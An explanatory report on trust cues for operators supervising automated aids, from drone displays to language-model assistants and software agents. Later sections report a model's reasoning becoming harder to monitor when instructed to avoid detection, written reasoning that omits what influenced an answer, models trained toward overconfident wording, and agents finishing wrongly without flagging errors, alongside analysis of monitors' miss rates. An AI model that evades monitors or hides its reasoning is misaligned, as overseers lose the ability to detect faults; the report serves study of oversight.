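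With two plans, researchers can measure correct acceptance and correct rejection separately. If the top plan is the better one in six of ten missions, an operator who always accepts it is right 60% of the time. If a more transparent display leads the operator to reject three of the four bad recommendations and one of the six good ones, accuracy rises to 80%. The same operator could report less trust on a questionnaire, even though their decisions had improved.

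*Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that people and agents performed better together as transparency increased, and that participants calibrated their trust more appropriately. It covers interfaces for IMPACT and for a ground robot that accompanies soldiers.

The drawbacks of transparency are less clear. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarizes two experiments, found that greater transparency does not necessarily increase the workload that operators report. However, Wang (2023) reports in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* that Stowers and colleagues (2020) found that additional information helped people respond correctly to an agent's plans for several drones but slowed them down.

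These findings are compatible, because a person can take longer over a decision without feeling busier. A few extra seconds hardly matter to someone with one decision to make, but they could leave one vehicle unserved when five are waiting, and a workload questionnaire might not reveal it.

Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. In *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, greater transparency raised trust up to a point, but adding uncertainty raised it no further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, showing uncertainty appeared to make the interface less usable, but performance and reliance on its key parts increased. These increases are a good reason to keep uncertainty in a display even if users find the display less pleasant. A display also has not failed if trust stops rising when it shows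 that the agent is unsure.

The positive results are less independent than they look, because these experiments all used displays based on the same transparency model, and some of the papers may report data from the same participants.

### The ground-vehicle experiment

The US Army tested the levels separately with a simulated ground vehicle that travels with a squad of soldiers. The experiment used only one vehicle, but it helps show how much information an operator will use. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, randomly assigned 45 students to three groups of 15.

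One group saw icons for the current state of the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. A second group also saw red and green zones for conditions, such as difficult terrain or radio jamming, that helped explain changes in those resources. The last group saw all of this and icons for the vehicle's predicted state at the end of the route, and the opacity of each zone showed how certain it was. Participants watched the vehicle travel through six scenarios and answered questions about what was happening.

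| Display | Average score on four questions all groups could answer | Trust before and after (scale of 11 to 77) | Item most often named as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current status | 78% | 54.6, then 52.7 | Current status icons, 14 people |
| Status and reasons | 78% | 57.2, then 60.7 | Zones, 11 people |
| Status, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 76% | 61.5, then 60.1 | Current status icons, 12 people |

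The averages give little support to Boyce and colleagues' prediction that awareness would rise with transparency, though they say the results partly support it. The difference between the groups was statistically significant across the four questions taken together, but the group with the least information did best on two of them, the ones about which resources were currently green and which one the vehicle needed to worry about least. Follow-up comparisons found no significant difference on any single question. The groups with zones did much better on questions about the zones, but the remaining group had never seen any.

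On one questionnaire, trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasons, and the groups' changes in trust differed significantly (p = 0.045). The changes did not differ significantly on a second questionnaire about trust in robots (p = 0.68). Reported workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

The last column shows the most useful result for designers. Nobody in the group with the fullest display named the predicted status icons or the uncertain zones as useful. Only three of them named the zones at all, compared with 11 in the group with fewer items to look at. Adding information seems to have led people to return to the simplest part of the display. They may have ignored the additions because the predictions looked so similar to the current status, and Boyce and colleagues suggest changing that.

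This result is less favourable than the plan-selection results, probably largely because the tasks differed. A person choosing between two plans can use reasons and predictions. The students watching the ground vehicle had nothing to accept, reject or change, so their extra knowledge could not improve a decision. Their higher trust was not necessarily a benefit either, because the experiment did not test whether trust fell when less of it was warranted. Boyce and colleagues regard the experiment as a pilot study because it was small.

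### How much detail to show

Wang's dissertation at Virginia Tech treats detail as a matter of degree. The task comes from wilderness search and rescue, where a planner decides which parts of an area to search first. A computer model simulates where a lost person might have walked, and Wang tested four ways to draw its results:

- **Rings** around the person's last known position mark the distances within which the model gives a 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of finding them.
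- **A weighted map** colours each search segment by its probability.
- **A heat map** shows how the probability varies within the segments as well.
- **Trajectories** show the individual paths that the model simulated.

Twenty-five students used all four. In each round they assigned four teams to segments, and they had up to five rounds to find the person. They rated on seven-point scales how well they understood the model, which Wang calls transparency, and how much they trusted it. The table gives the median ratings and times.

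| Display, from least to most detail | Understanding | Trust | Time per round (rings = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 3.5 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Weighted map | 5.5 | 5.0 | 98 |
| Heat map | 5.8 | 5.2 | 102 |
| Trajectories | 5.0 | 5.3 | 137 |

Participants felt they understood the trajectories less well than the heat map, although the trajectories contained more information. Trust hardly changed after the first step up from the rings. The weighted map was the least mentally demanding of the four, probably because it gave each segment one colour and the task was to choose segments.

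Wang concludes that the trajectories led to the most accurate but slowest decisions. The evidence is much stronger for the difference in speed than for the difference in accuracy. The displays did not differ significantly in the number of rounds needed to find the person, though the result was close (p = 0.06), and the advantage of trajectories over rings was not significant after Wang's correction for multiple comparisons.

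The extra time is large enough to matter in a fleet. If a more detailed display lengthened a 15-second visit by a third, to 20 seconds, the fan-out in the earlier example would fall from five to four.

In a second study, however, the most detailed of three fixed displays received the highest ratings for both understanding and trust. Trust grew most slowly with the middle display and reached the lowest level. Wang suggests that more detail helps until it overloads people. That is plausible, but a designer can't use it to predict how much detail will be too much. The displays also differed in how they were drawn, as Wang acknowledges, so a heat map may do well because it is a good picture rather than because it has the right amount of detail.

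The second study also tried a display that changed its level of detail according to the participant's current trust. Trust grew about as fast and as high as with the most detailed display, without always showing all the detail. This could save an operator a lot of reading. But both studies mainly examined how to build trust, and the first did not examine whether trust was well calibrated. A display that adds detail until the operator trusts the model would do harm when the model was wrong. It would be safer to add detail when the model's evidence is weak or the decision is close.

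### Showing the limits of the work

Ecological interface design starts with the limits on the work, such as fuel, time and terrain, and shows where a situation stands in relation to them. The operator can then check a plan against those limits instead of relying on the automation's assessment of its own plan. Kilgore and Voshell (2014) apply this approach to mixed teams of unmanned vehicles. They want operators to be able to see and reason about the results of automated support, and to direct what the system does next.

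In an invented example, a planner sends a small drone to inspect a bridge six kilometres away and a ground vehicle to deliver equipment there. An ordinary display shows two routes and "plan confidence 90%". An ecological display shows the 14 kilometres the drone can fly in today's wind next to the 15 kilometres the plan requires, 12 for the round trip and three for the inspection. It also shades the slopes that are too steep for the ground vehicle. The operator can see that the drone's flight is a kilometre too long and could shorten the inspection without rejecting the rest of the plan.

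Vehicles in a mixed team have different limits. A hill may stop the ground vehicle but not the drone, while a strong wind may do the opposite. A general trust score for each vehicle would not show which conditions limit it.

The approach also helps with some shared faults. If the wind picks up, every drone's range shrinks at once, and the operator can see the common cause. But the sensors and models used to calculate the limits can also be wrong. If the wind reading is stuck at this morning's value, the display will show a precise but incorrect range, so the operator still needs to see how old the reading is.

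Drawing every limit for every vehicle would soon fill the screen, and it isn't obvious how many vehicles an operator could check this way. Kilgore and Voshell present design strategies with examples, and argue for them based on what people need to see. They don't compare operators' decisions, so they don't show that operators with these displays catch more bad plans.

### Crewed fighters and drone groups in 2025 and 2026

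Designers of future fighter aircraft face the same problem, but with less screen space and a pilot who has less time. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, describe a display for a pilot who directs several drones (eight in their example). They developed it at the German Aerospace Center with help from fighter pilots. The drones carry out most of the plan themselves, while the pilot supervises, chooses between alternative plans and changes them where necessary.

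The display arranges information about a plan in five levels. The top level shows the mission's expected success rate. The second shows how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how risky it is, and the third shows what these depend on, such as timing, use of resources and the danger to each group of aircraft. These three levels are always visible. The pilot can open the lower two, which include information like flight performance and the state of an engine.

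Icons are light grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. This is a compromise between an ecological display that shows everything and a "dark" display that shows only what is wrong. If a problem arises with the current plan, such as an air-defence system appearing near the target, the planner proposes alternatives. The pilot can compare two of them side by side, with matching colours on the map and in the timetable.

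The side-by-side view presents the trade-off well because the pilot can see that one plan risks more drones for a better chance of hitting the target. The success rate at the top is more doubtful. In one example, a plan that meets 60% of the objectives with a risk of 80% has an expected success rate of 40%, which equals the average of 60% and 20% (100% minus the risk). If the planner calculates it that way, the figure is a score, not a probability, and a pilot who read it as four chances in ten would be misled. Even a properly calculated probability would come from the system that proposed the plan, so the pilot would also need to know how often its past estimates had been right.

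Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the display with pilots. They cite earlier simulator studies in which airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal system states using the same style of icons. Those results support using the icons to signal that something is wrong, but they don't show that pilots will choose the better of two plans or notice when the planner has overlooked a threat.

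Perkins and colleagues' 2025 study provides a result about how many robots people can manage, but not about any particular cue. In a 2025 search experiment, Williams and colleagues modelled how trust in a group of robots rises and falls, but did not compare displays. Together, these three works offer a promising layout and better models of the operator, but none tests whether a trust cue helps someone direct a swarm or a flight of armed drones.

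### An overview for eight survey drones

In the invented example, the operator now has eight survey drones waiting to take off. Three have routes in fog, two over fields and one over a reservoir. The display for a single drone had three items: the aid's record in the present weather, the hazard closest to the route, and the age of the forecast. Showing all three items for each drone would make 24 items, which would take two minutes to read at five seconds each.

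Most of that is repetition, because all eight routes share the same aid and forecast. If the display shows the record in fog and the forecast's age once for the group, ten items remain. If it also hides the nearest hazard on clear routes until the operator asks for it, five remain, which take 25 seconds.

| Shown for each drone | Shown once for the group |
|---|---|
| The aid's classification, with a dashed border in fog | The aid's record in fog, as 20 dots |
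| Nearest hazard and its distance, on foggy routes | Age of the weather forecast |
| Whether the route crosses a field or the reservoir | A warning when an input that all the drones share has failed |
| A mark if the aid was not designed for this type of drone | Time left before the first takeoff |

The table doesn't show an average confidence for the fleet, because seven good classifications would hide a bad one. The mark for an unsuitable drone has to stay with that drone, because the group's record in fog doesn't apply to it.

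The overview should also put the reservoir route first, because the operator may not have time to judge every route. Judging a route takes five minutes, so if all the drones take off in ten minutes, the operator can judge only two of the three foggy routes. Compared with accepting the aid's answer, judging a field route saves an average of seven minutes, while judging the reservoir route saves an average of 55, because a wrong decision there wastes five hours. An operator who works through the list by drone number might judge both field routes and save 14 minutes on average, whereas one who starts with the reservoir and then judges a field route would save 62.

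If the forecast feed stops, the display should show one warning that names the cause and play one sound. Eight separate alarms would suggest eight problems, and the operator might start judging all the routes without the aid, which would take 40 minutes, instead of restoring the feed. The eight "safe" labels should also turn grey, because an operator looking closely at one drone may not see a banner at the top of the screen.

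Once the eight drones are flying, the operator has to visit each in turn. Suppose each visit takes 15 seconds and a drone can fly unattended for up to 120 seconds. A round of visits takes 120 seconds, so each drone is unattended for 105 seconds, which is within the limit. If reading cues adds five seconds to every visit, the round takes 160 seconds and each drone is unattended for 140, which is too long. If the operator instead reads a single five-second group cue once per round, each drone is unattended for 110 seconds, and one person can still supervise all eight.

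## What changes when the decision aid is a language model?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes an answer to whatever a person types. The route classifier in the survey drone example gives one of two answers to one question, so the company can count how often it is right in fog. If the company replaces the classifier with an assistant built on a language model, the operator can still ask whether a route is safe, but can also ask which drone should survey the north field first, or have the assistant draft a permit application.

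The aid's record, the most useful item on the old display, is much harder to compile for a language model. A permit application with one wrong altitude is hard to score as right or wrong. The company also has to decide which past requests count as similar. If it sorted 300 requests by 20 types and three kinds of weather, each group would have an average of five. Three right out of five is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Accuracy can also vary within a type, because the model may give the correct wind limit for a popular drone and make one up for a rare drone.

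A language model's fluency is also a trust cue, although nobody designed it as one. People usually need some knowledge of a subject to explain it fluently, so fluency is fair evidence that a human adviser knows the subject. But a language model writes fluently whether or not its answer is right. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, its fluency is available and easy to detect but has little relevance.

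### Confidence in words

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from a model's text whether its answers are right. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which software can read but users normally don't see. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

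The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would score 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People who read the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations barely conveyed. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to think the answers were more accurate than they were. The size of that overestimate may differ in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The models are also old. The gap between the two columns is more likely to persist, since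 a better model can still explain its remaining errors fluently.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. They began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the third kind gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

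People's confidence followed the wording, as a designer would hope. But it also rose with the length of the explanation, and the extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The score on the measure in the table was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. A display that doesn't limit the length of explanations therefore adds a misleading cue. The designer could fix their length, or collapse them so that the operator sees the answer and its confidence first.

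Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to match. Nobody used a system designed to match them. In the selected trials, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers, though the model's own confidence generally remained better calibrated.

Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. They could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with, so the task did not meet the second condition for being trust-critical. The same hedge could be valuable to a drone operator who can look up the wind limit in the manual. A link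 to the manual beside the hedge would help.

The source of the hedge also matters. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reviews research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. One likely reason is that developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain. An operator who trusts the model's own "definitely" could therefore do worse than one who ignores it. It is safer for separate software to choose the wording, using a measured confidence that the designer has checked against results.

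The same paper stresses that well-calibrated wording does not settle how people will act on it. It cites Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that expressions of medium uncertainty increased trust, and Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations increased reliance. If "I'm fairly sure" makes an assistant seem more honest, a developer could add it to every answer and gain trust without changing the accuracy of any of them. The phrase would fail Liao and Sundar's test for warranted cues, because it would stay the same if the developer swapped in a worse model.

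Verbal confidence ratings are also coarse. The drone operator's threshold for a route over a field is 67%, so if "somewhat sure" covers 50% to 80%, it includes both routes the operator should accept and routes the operator should judge. The designer can move the boundary between two phrases to the threshold, or show a numerical confidence where the model can supply a tested one.

### Written reasoning as a process cue

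Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and a display can show this text in full or in summary. It looks like the process information that the Royal Majesty's officers lacked. A knowledgeable reader can check whether the argument is sound, but even careful reading will not establish whether the text describes what actually produced the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, the designer has to change a possible influence and see whether the answer changes. In the drone example, the designer could submit 100 routes twice, adding a remark the second time that the manager expects the route to be fine. Suppose that 30 classifications change from unsafe to safe, but the written reasoning mentions the remark in only 12 of those cases. In the other 18, the operator would read about wind and masts without learning that the remark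 had changed the answer. The test should also include repeated runs without the remark, since a model's answers can vary by chance. Even then, it covers only the influences that the designer thought to insert, so a good result does not prove that the reasoning is complete.

The quality of this cue can change when the developer updates the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another program, can detect problems in a model's behaviour, here from its written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling this a "substantial decrease".

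OpenAI adds that the finding rests largely on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

If both findings hold, the model became more trustworthy while its reasoning became weaker evidence of trustworthiness. An operator could not detect this from the text on the screen, so a company that relies on displayed reasoning should repeat its tests with every new model version. OpenAI's result is less informative about everyday explanations, because looking for misconduct is a different task from deciding whether a route is safe.

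There is evidence that people judge a model's stated reasoning poorly, even where they can check it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged chains of reasoning containing different types of error. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and people who reported more agreement and trust detected fewer errors. Omitted steps were hard to detect, perhaps because everyday arguments often leave premises unstated and readers fill them in.

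These are correlations, so they don't show that trust made people careless. The same pattern would appear if people who missed an error kept trusting the aid because they had no reason to stop. Either way, an operator who already thinks a route is safe is unlikely to find the missing step in an argument for its safety.

Researchers are now comparing ways to present a model's reasoning, and the questions they ask participants measure different things. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions, including the full reasoning and a summary, and showed them eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. One question was whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. A "yes" would show that the participant found the explanation satisfying, but people can also find a false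 explanation satisfying.

*ReTrace* (2025) tests interactive diagrams of reasoning with questions whose answers are easier to check, such as at which step the model became confident and what percentage of the text is devoted to verification. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) separates three abilities: understanding how the steps depend on one another, finding the step where an error starts, and trusting the output as much as the visible evidence supports. Designers need to test all three, because a tidy flowchart could help people understand how the steps depend on one another without helping them find where an error starts.

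For the drone assistant, this suggests labelling the text "written working" instead of "why the assistant chose this", so that the operator can treat it as an argument to check. A claim such as "The mast is 30 metres from the route" is useful if it matches the map, whatever part it played in the model's choice. The display should extract such claims and link each to its source, with the full text one click away.

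### When the advice conflicts with other evidence

Linked sources will sometimes contradict the assistant. Fike and colleagues use the term "informational conflict" for cases where an AI's advice diverges from other available evidence or from what the person expected. They reviewed six empirical studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations and found that researchers rarely create such conflicts deliberately. Two of the studies concerned ChatGPT, and neither measured whether people relied on it less after it was wrong.

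The most relevant study, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), introduced errors into an aid's advice. Participants' trust ratings fell modestly, and their reliance fell even less. In another study, by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), higher risk affected participants' reported trust more than their behaviour. A conflict that makes an operator uneasy may therefore leave the decision unchanged. Six studies are too few to establish how common this is, and none formally analysed calibration.

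Fike and colleagues recommend testing prompts that draw attention to disagreement, along with confidence displays and a pause for reflection after errors. An example shows why disagreement could be an unusually informative cue. Suppose the language-model assistant classifies 85% of routes correctly, and a simple program that measures distances on a map classifies 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

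| | Share of routes | Assistant is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 78% | 98% |
| They disagree | 22% | 39% |

The operator can concentrate on about a fifth of the routes, and can find them without a confidence estimate from the model. The display should show the two distances to the mast side by side, with the source and date of each, before the word "safe". If the prompt read only "Sources disagree", the operator would have to search for the difference.

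The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the assistant gets its distances from the same map, an error in the map produces agreement on a wrong answer, as shared inputs did on the Royal Majesty. A second language model is also a doubtful check, because two models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

### Supervising software agents

A language model becomes an agent when it can act through tools, for example by operating a web browser or running code. Its supervisor has to judge a sequence of actions as well as the final answer. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source interface that Microsoft built for studying this kind of work. It lets one person run several tasks at once, each in its own session.

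Before a task starts, the interface shows the agent's plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept. The agent then works in a browser that the user can watch and take over. Each part of the interface gives the user some evidence, but leaves something out:

| Display element | What the user can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | What the agent intends to do | Whether it can do it |
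| Progress bar | How many steps it has marked complete | Whether it did them correctly |
| Approval request | That a risky action comes next | Risky actions that the filter missed |
| Action log and screenshots | What the agent did and which pages it used | Better sources it never opened |
| Red dot on a session | That the agent needs input | Errors the agent has not noticed |

The plan is the only one of these cues that the user sees before any work begins, when a correction takes the least effort. If the user knows that an official shop sells a part and the plan names another site, they can prevent the error by changing one line.

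Whether the agent requests approval depends on how reversible the action is. Developers mark each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent always requests approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a separate language model judges whether each click needs approval. If the agent doesn't request approval, that may be because of the model's judgement, so it does not prove that the action is harmless.

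Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the interface for an hour each. Each participant ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and comparing the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets. The average usability score was about 75 out of 100. The study shows how people used the cues, but it had no comparison interface, so it can't show that the cues improved their decisions.

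Six of the 12 participants thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted it to ask before paying. Four wanted a third option besides approve and reject. This is sensible, because a user who wants the same pizza from another branch can't express that with either button.

People checked results in very different ways. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at the results as they appeared. Several wanted the relevant part of the page marked in the screenshots, which would point them to the evidence in a long visual log. Two found it hard to resume a task they had left.

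One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. The participant may have been right not to check, even though this looks like overtrust, because checking takes time and a wrong ticket price in a test has no consequences. The study can't show whether the same person would check an agent that was booking real flights.

A separate test gives some idea of how far an operator can trust a session in which the agent never asks for help. Mozannar and colleagues ran 162 benchmark tasks with a second language model playing the user. When this simulated user had extra information about each task, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. No person looked at the display, so the increase measures the value of good help. But the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks and left the final answer to the simulated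 user in another 18% at most. About 48% of tasks ended wrongly, so in at least 20% the agent gave a wrong answer without asking for help. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and newer ones should fail less often, but the red dot would still not signal any error that the agent doesn't detect.

Some better cues come from outside the model's text. On another set of web tasks, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and unsuccessful ones 237. A label such as "running for 4 minutes, usually 2" would give the user a reason to check the run, though the times of successful and unsuccessful runs overlap too much to identify failures by time alone.

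A task's outcome can also provide a trust cue. In one set of browser games, completing a game reveals a password, so the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. Most tasks offer no such signal, and the agent has to decide for itself when it is done. A display should distinguish the agent's report that it has finished from external confirmation, such as an order number sent by a restaurant.

### Too many agents to watch

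A session list works when an operator has three tasks to oversee, but AI agents can run in far larger numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes measuring oversight of AI agents, among other things. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform in August.

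At five seconds per agent, checking each one once would take about 42 hours. Shortening each cue to one second would still leave more than eight hours of reading. The number of agents exceeds one person's fan-out, the number of machines that person can serve. Many employees presumably share the work of directing these agents, but anyone responsible for the whole platform needs a display organized around something other than the individual agent.

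Anthropic uses software to filter its AI agents' work before staff review it. One system screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions, roughly one every two minutes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a second system that examines agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

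The reviewer of those 50 cases needs to see why the filter chose each one, with a link to the relevant action and what came before it. Cases with a common cause should appear together, because agents running on the same model can all make the same mistake. The filter is also a new decision aid that the reviewer has to judge, and its errors are mostly in the transcripts that nobody sees.

Suppose that in one week 40 of the 50 escalated cases are serious, and so are 60 of the 99,950 cases that were not escalated. To the reviewer, the filter looks right 80% of the time, but it has caught only 40% of the serious cases. Reading 200 randomly chosen transcripts that were not escalated would give only an 11% chance of finding any of the 60.

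A check that takes less work is to insert transcripts with known faults and display how many the filter escalates, such as "caught 8 of the last 20 test cases". This has the same form as the drone aid's record in fog, and it gives the reviewer evidence about misses that the queue can't provide. The count covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to insert, so the display should list them beside it.

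## How are trust cue displays tested, and what do the results show?

A designer can test a trust cue by giving people the same aid with different displays and comparing their decisions. Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the aid. A higher rating for one display shows only that it raised trust. To judge whether that added trust was warranted, the designer also needs to know how often the aid was wrong and whether people noticed.

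Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations in a test, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Operators use either display A or display B, and rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a right decision.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 78 | 86 |

Operators accept 94 recommendations with display A and 78 with display B. A may well produce more trust, but operators make eight more correct decisions with B. If operators with no display accepted every recommendation, they would be right 80 times, slightly more often than with A. Accepting everything is therefore a useful benchmark for any test, along with the accuracy of operators working alone.

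*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports a similar result from an experiment with an aid that was right 87% of the time. Explanations raised people's average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they followed wrong advice, which was about 71% of the time. Overall, people agreed with the aid on 87% of trials. These averages imply that at most about 82% of their decisions were right, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the aid.

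### Measures of appropriate reliance

The two basic measures are the hit rate, the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. These terms described an alarm earlier, but here they describe the operator. With display A, the operator has a hit rate of 95% and a correct rejection rate of 10%. With display B, the rates are 90% and 70%.

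Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, turns these rates into measures of sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well people tell right advice from wrong. Bias, written *c*, is how far they lean towards accepting or rejecting advice in general. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

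*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A *d′* of zero means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often, and a negative *c* means that they lean towards accepting. Display A has a *d′* of 0.36 and a *c* of −1.46, while B has a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of −0.38.

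A change in bias can still improve decisions. Suppose a new display raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 50% to 67%. Sensitivity stays at 0.84, so people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. But if the aid is right 80% of the time, they make between four and five more right decisions per 100 because they accept more of its advice. They also catch fewer of its errors, which may be unacceptable if those errors are dangerous. A test should therefore report overall accuracy and both acceptance rates.

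Most trust questionnaires ask people to rate general statements about the aid. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment on choosing unmanned vehicles for missions, participants answered a six-item questionnaire after each block of 100 missions. Such a rating can show that trust rose over a block, but not whether it fell on the missions where the aid was wrong. To measure that, participants would have to rate their trust in each recommendation separately, which interrupts the work and may make them check more carefully.

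People's use of an aid's advice also does not always match their beliefs about the aid. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A questionnaire alone would have overstated how useful that information was.

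Researchers usually measure workload by asking participants to rate it. In the unmanned vehicle experiment, participants had five seconds after each mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10. Low workload is good if decisions are accurate, but it can also mean that people have stopped checking the aid.

### The Modified Cooper-Harper scale

Comparing acceptance rates shows which display is better, but not what is wrong with the worse one. In *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues present a scale for finding specific faults. They adapted it from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles.

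The operator follows a flowchart with three questions. Can the operator complete the mission task safely? Does the display help to complete it? Does the display help with replanning, if the mission needs any? At the first "no", the operator picks a fault from a short list. If every answer is "yes", the operator chooses between the two best ratings.

| Rating | Fault | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Critical information is missing, impossible to find, or too slow to retrieve | Mandatory redesign |
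| 9 | The controls are confusing or easy to misuse | Mandatory redesign |
| 8 | Clutter distracts, or alerts fail to attract attention in time | Requires improvement |
| 7 | The display doesn't show what changed while the operator was on another task | Requires improvement |
| 6 | The operator has to find and combine related information | Requires improvement |
| 5 | Carrying out a decision takes too many steps | Requires improvement |
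| 4 | The display offers no alternatives, predicted consequences or uncertainty | Warrants improvement |
| 3 | The operator can't adjust the constraints behind the options | Warrants improvement |
| 2 | Only minor matters of preference | Acceptable |
| 1 | None that the operator has to compensate for | Acceptable |

Donmez and colleagues tested an earlier version on 60 students, who spent 15 minutes supervising either one simulated aircraft or four simulated ground robots. Of the 57 who reported faults, 86% said the scale helped them do so, and 32% said they could not have recognized the faults without it. Half the students used a version rewritten for their mission. Nine of the 15 students who supervised robots with that version reported that it was hard to send a robot to the right place because they misjudged distances or which way the robot was facing, compared with none of the 15 who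 used the general version.

Students who more often misused the controls gave worse ratings, which Donmez and colleagues treat as preliminary evidence that the scale is valid. This evidence is weak because the two displays' ratings did not differ significantly. The students who struggled may have blamed a display that others found easy. The experiment also did not compare the scale with other ways of finding faults, such as expert review.

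A more serious weakness for trust cues is that the scale depends on the operator knowing that something went wrong. Donmez and colleagues use the Royal Majesty as their example of a rating of 8, but they know how the voyage ended. An officer who filled in the scale an hour before the grounding would probably have answered that the ship could complete its voyage safely. A display that hides uncertainty also gets only a 4, even when hiding it makes the task unsafe. The scale would work better if operators used the display while the aid made mistakes, then learned about those mistakes before rating the display.

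### What the reviews found

Most of the pooled evidence concerns transparency, which includes many trust cues as well as information about the aid's goals and plans. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five studies and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, although further information made it worse in some studies. Results were mixed on whether showing uncertainty raises trust. In a second review, Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) examined five experiments and found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but more information did not consistently improve performance.

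The broadest narrative review is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, about half of them military. They found that transparency had a promising effect on operators' performance and situation awareness, without adding workload, when operators responded to an agent's proposals or supervised the agent.

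Van de Merwe and colleagues counted how many results showed an improvement, a decline or no effect, and did not calculate an average effect. Such a count can hide a real benefit. If transparency helped in all 17 experiments, but each had only a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, about seven would count as improvements and ten as no effect. A count also doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

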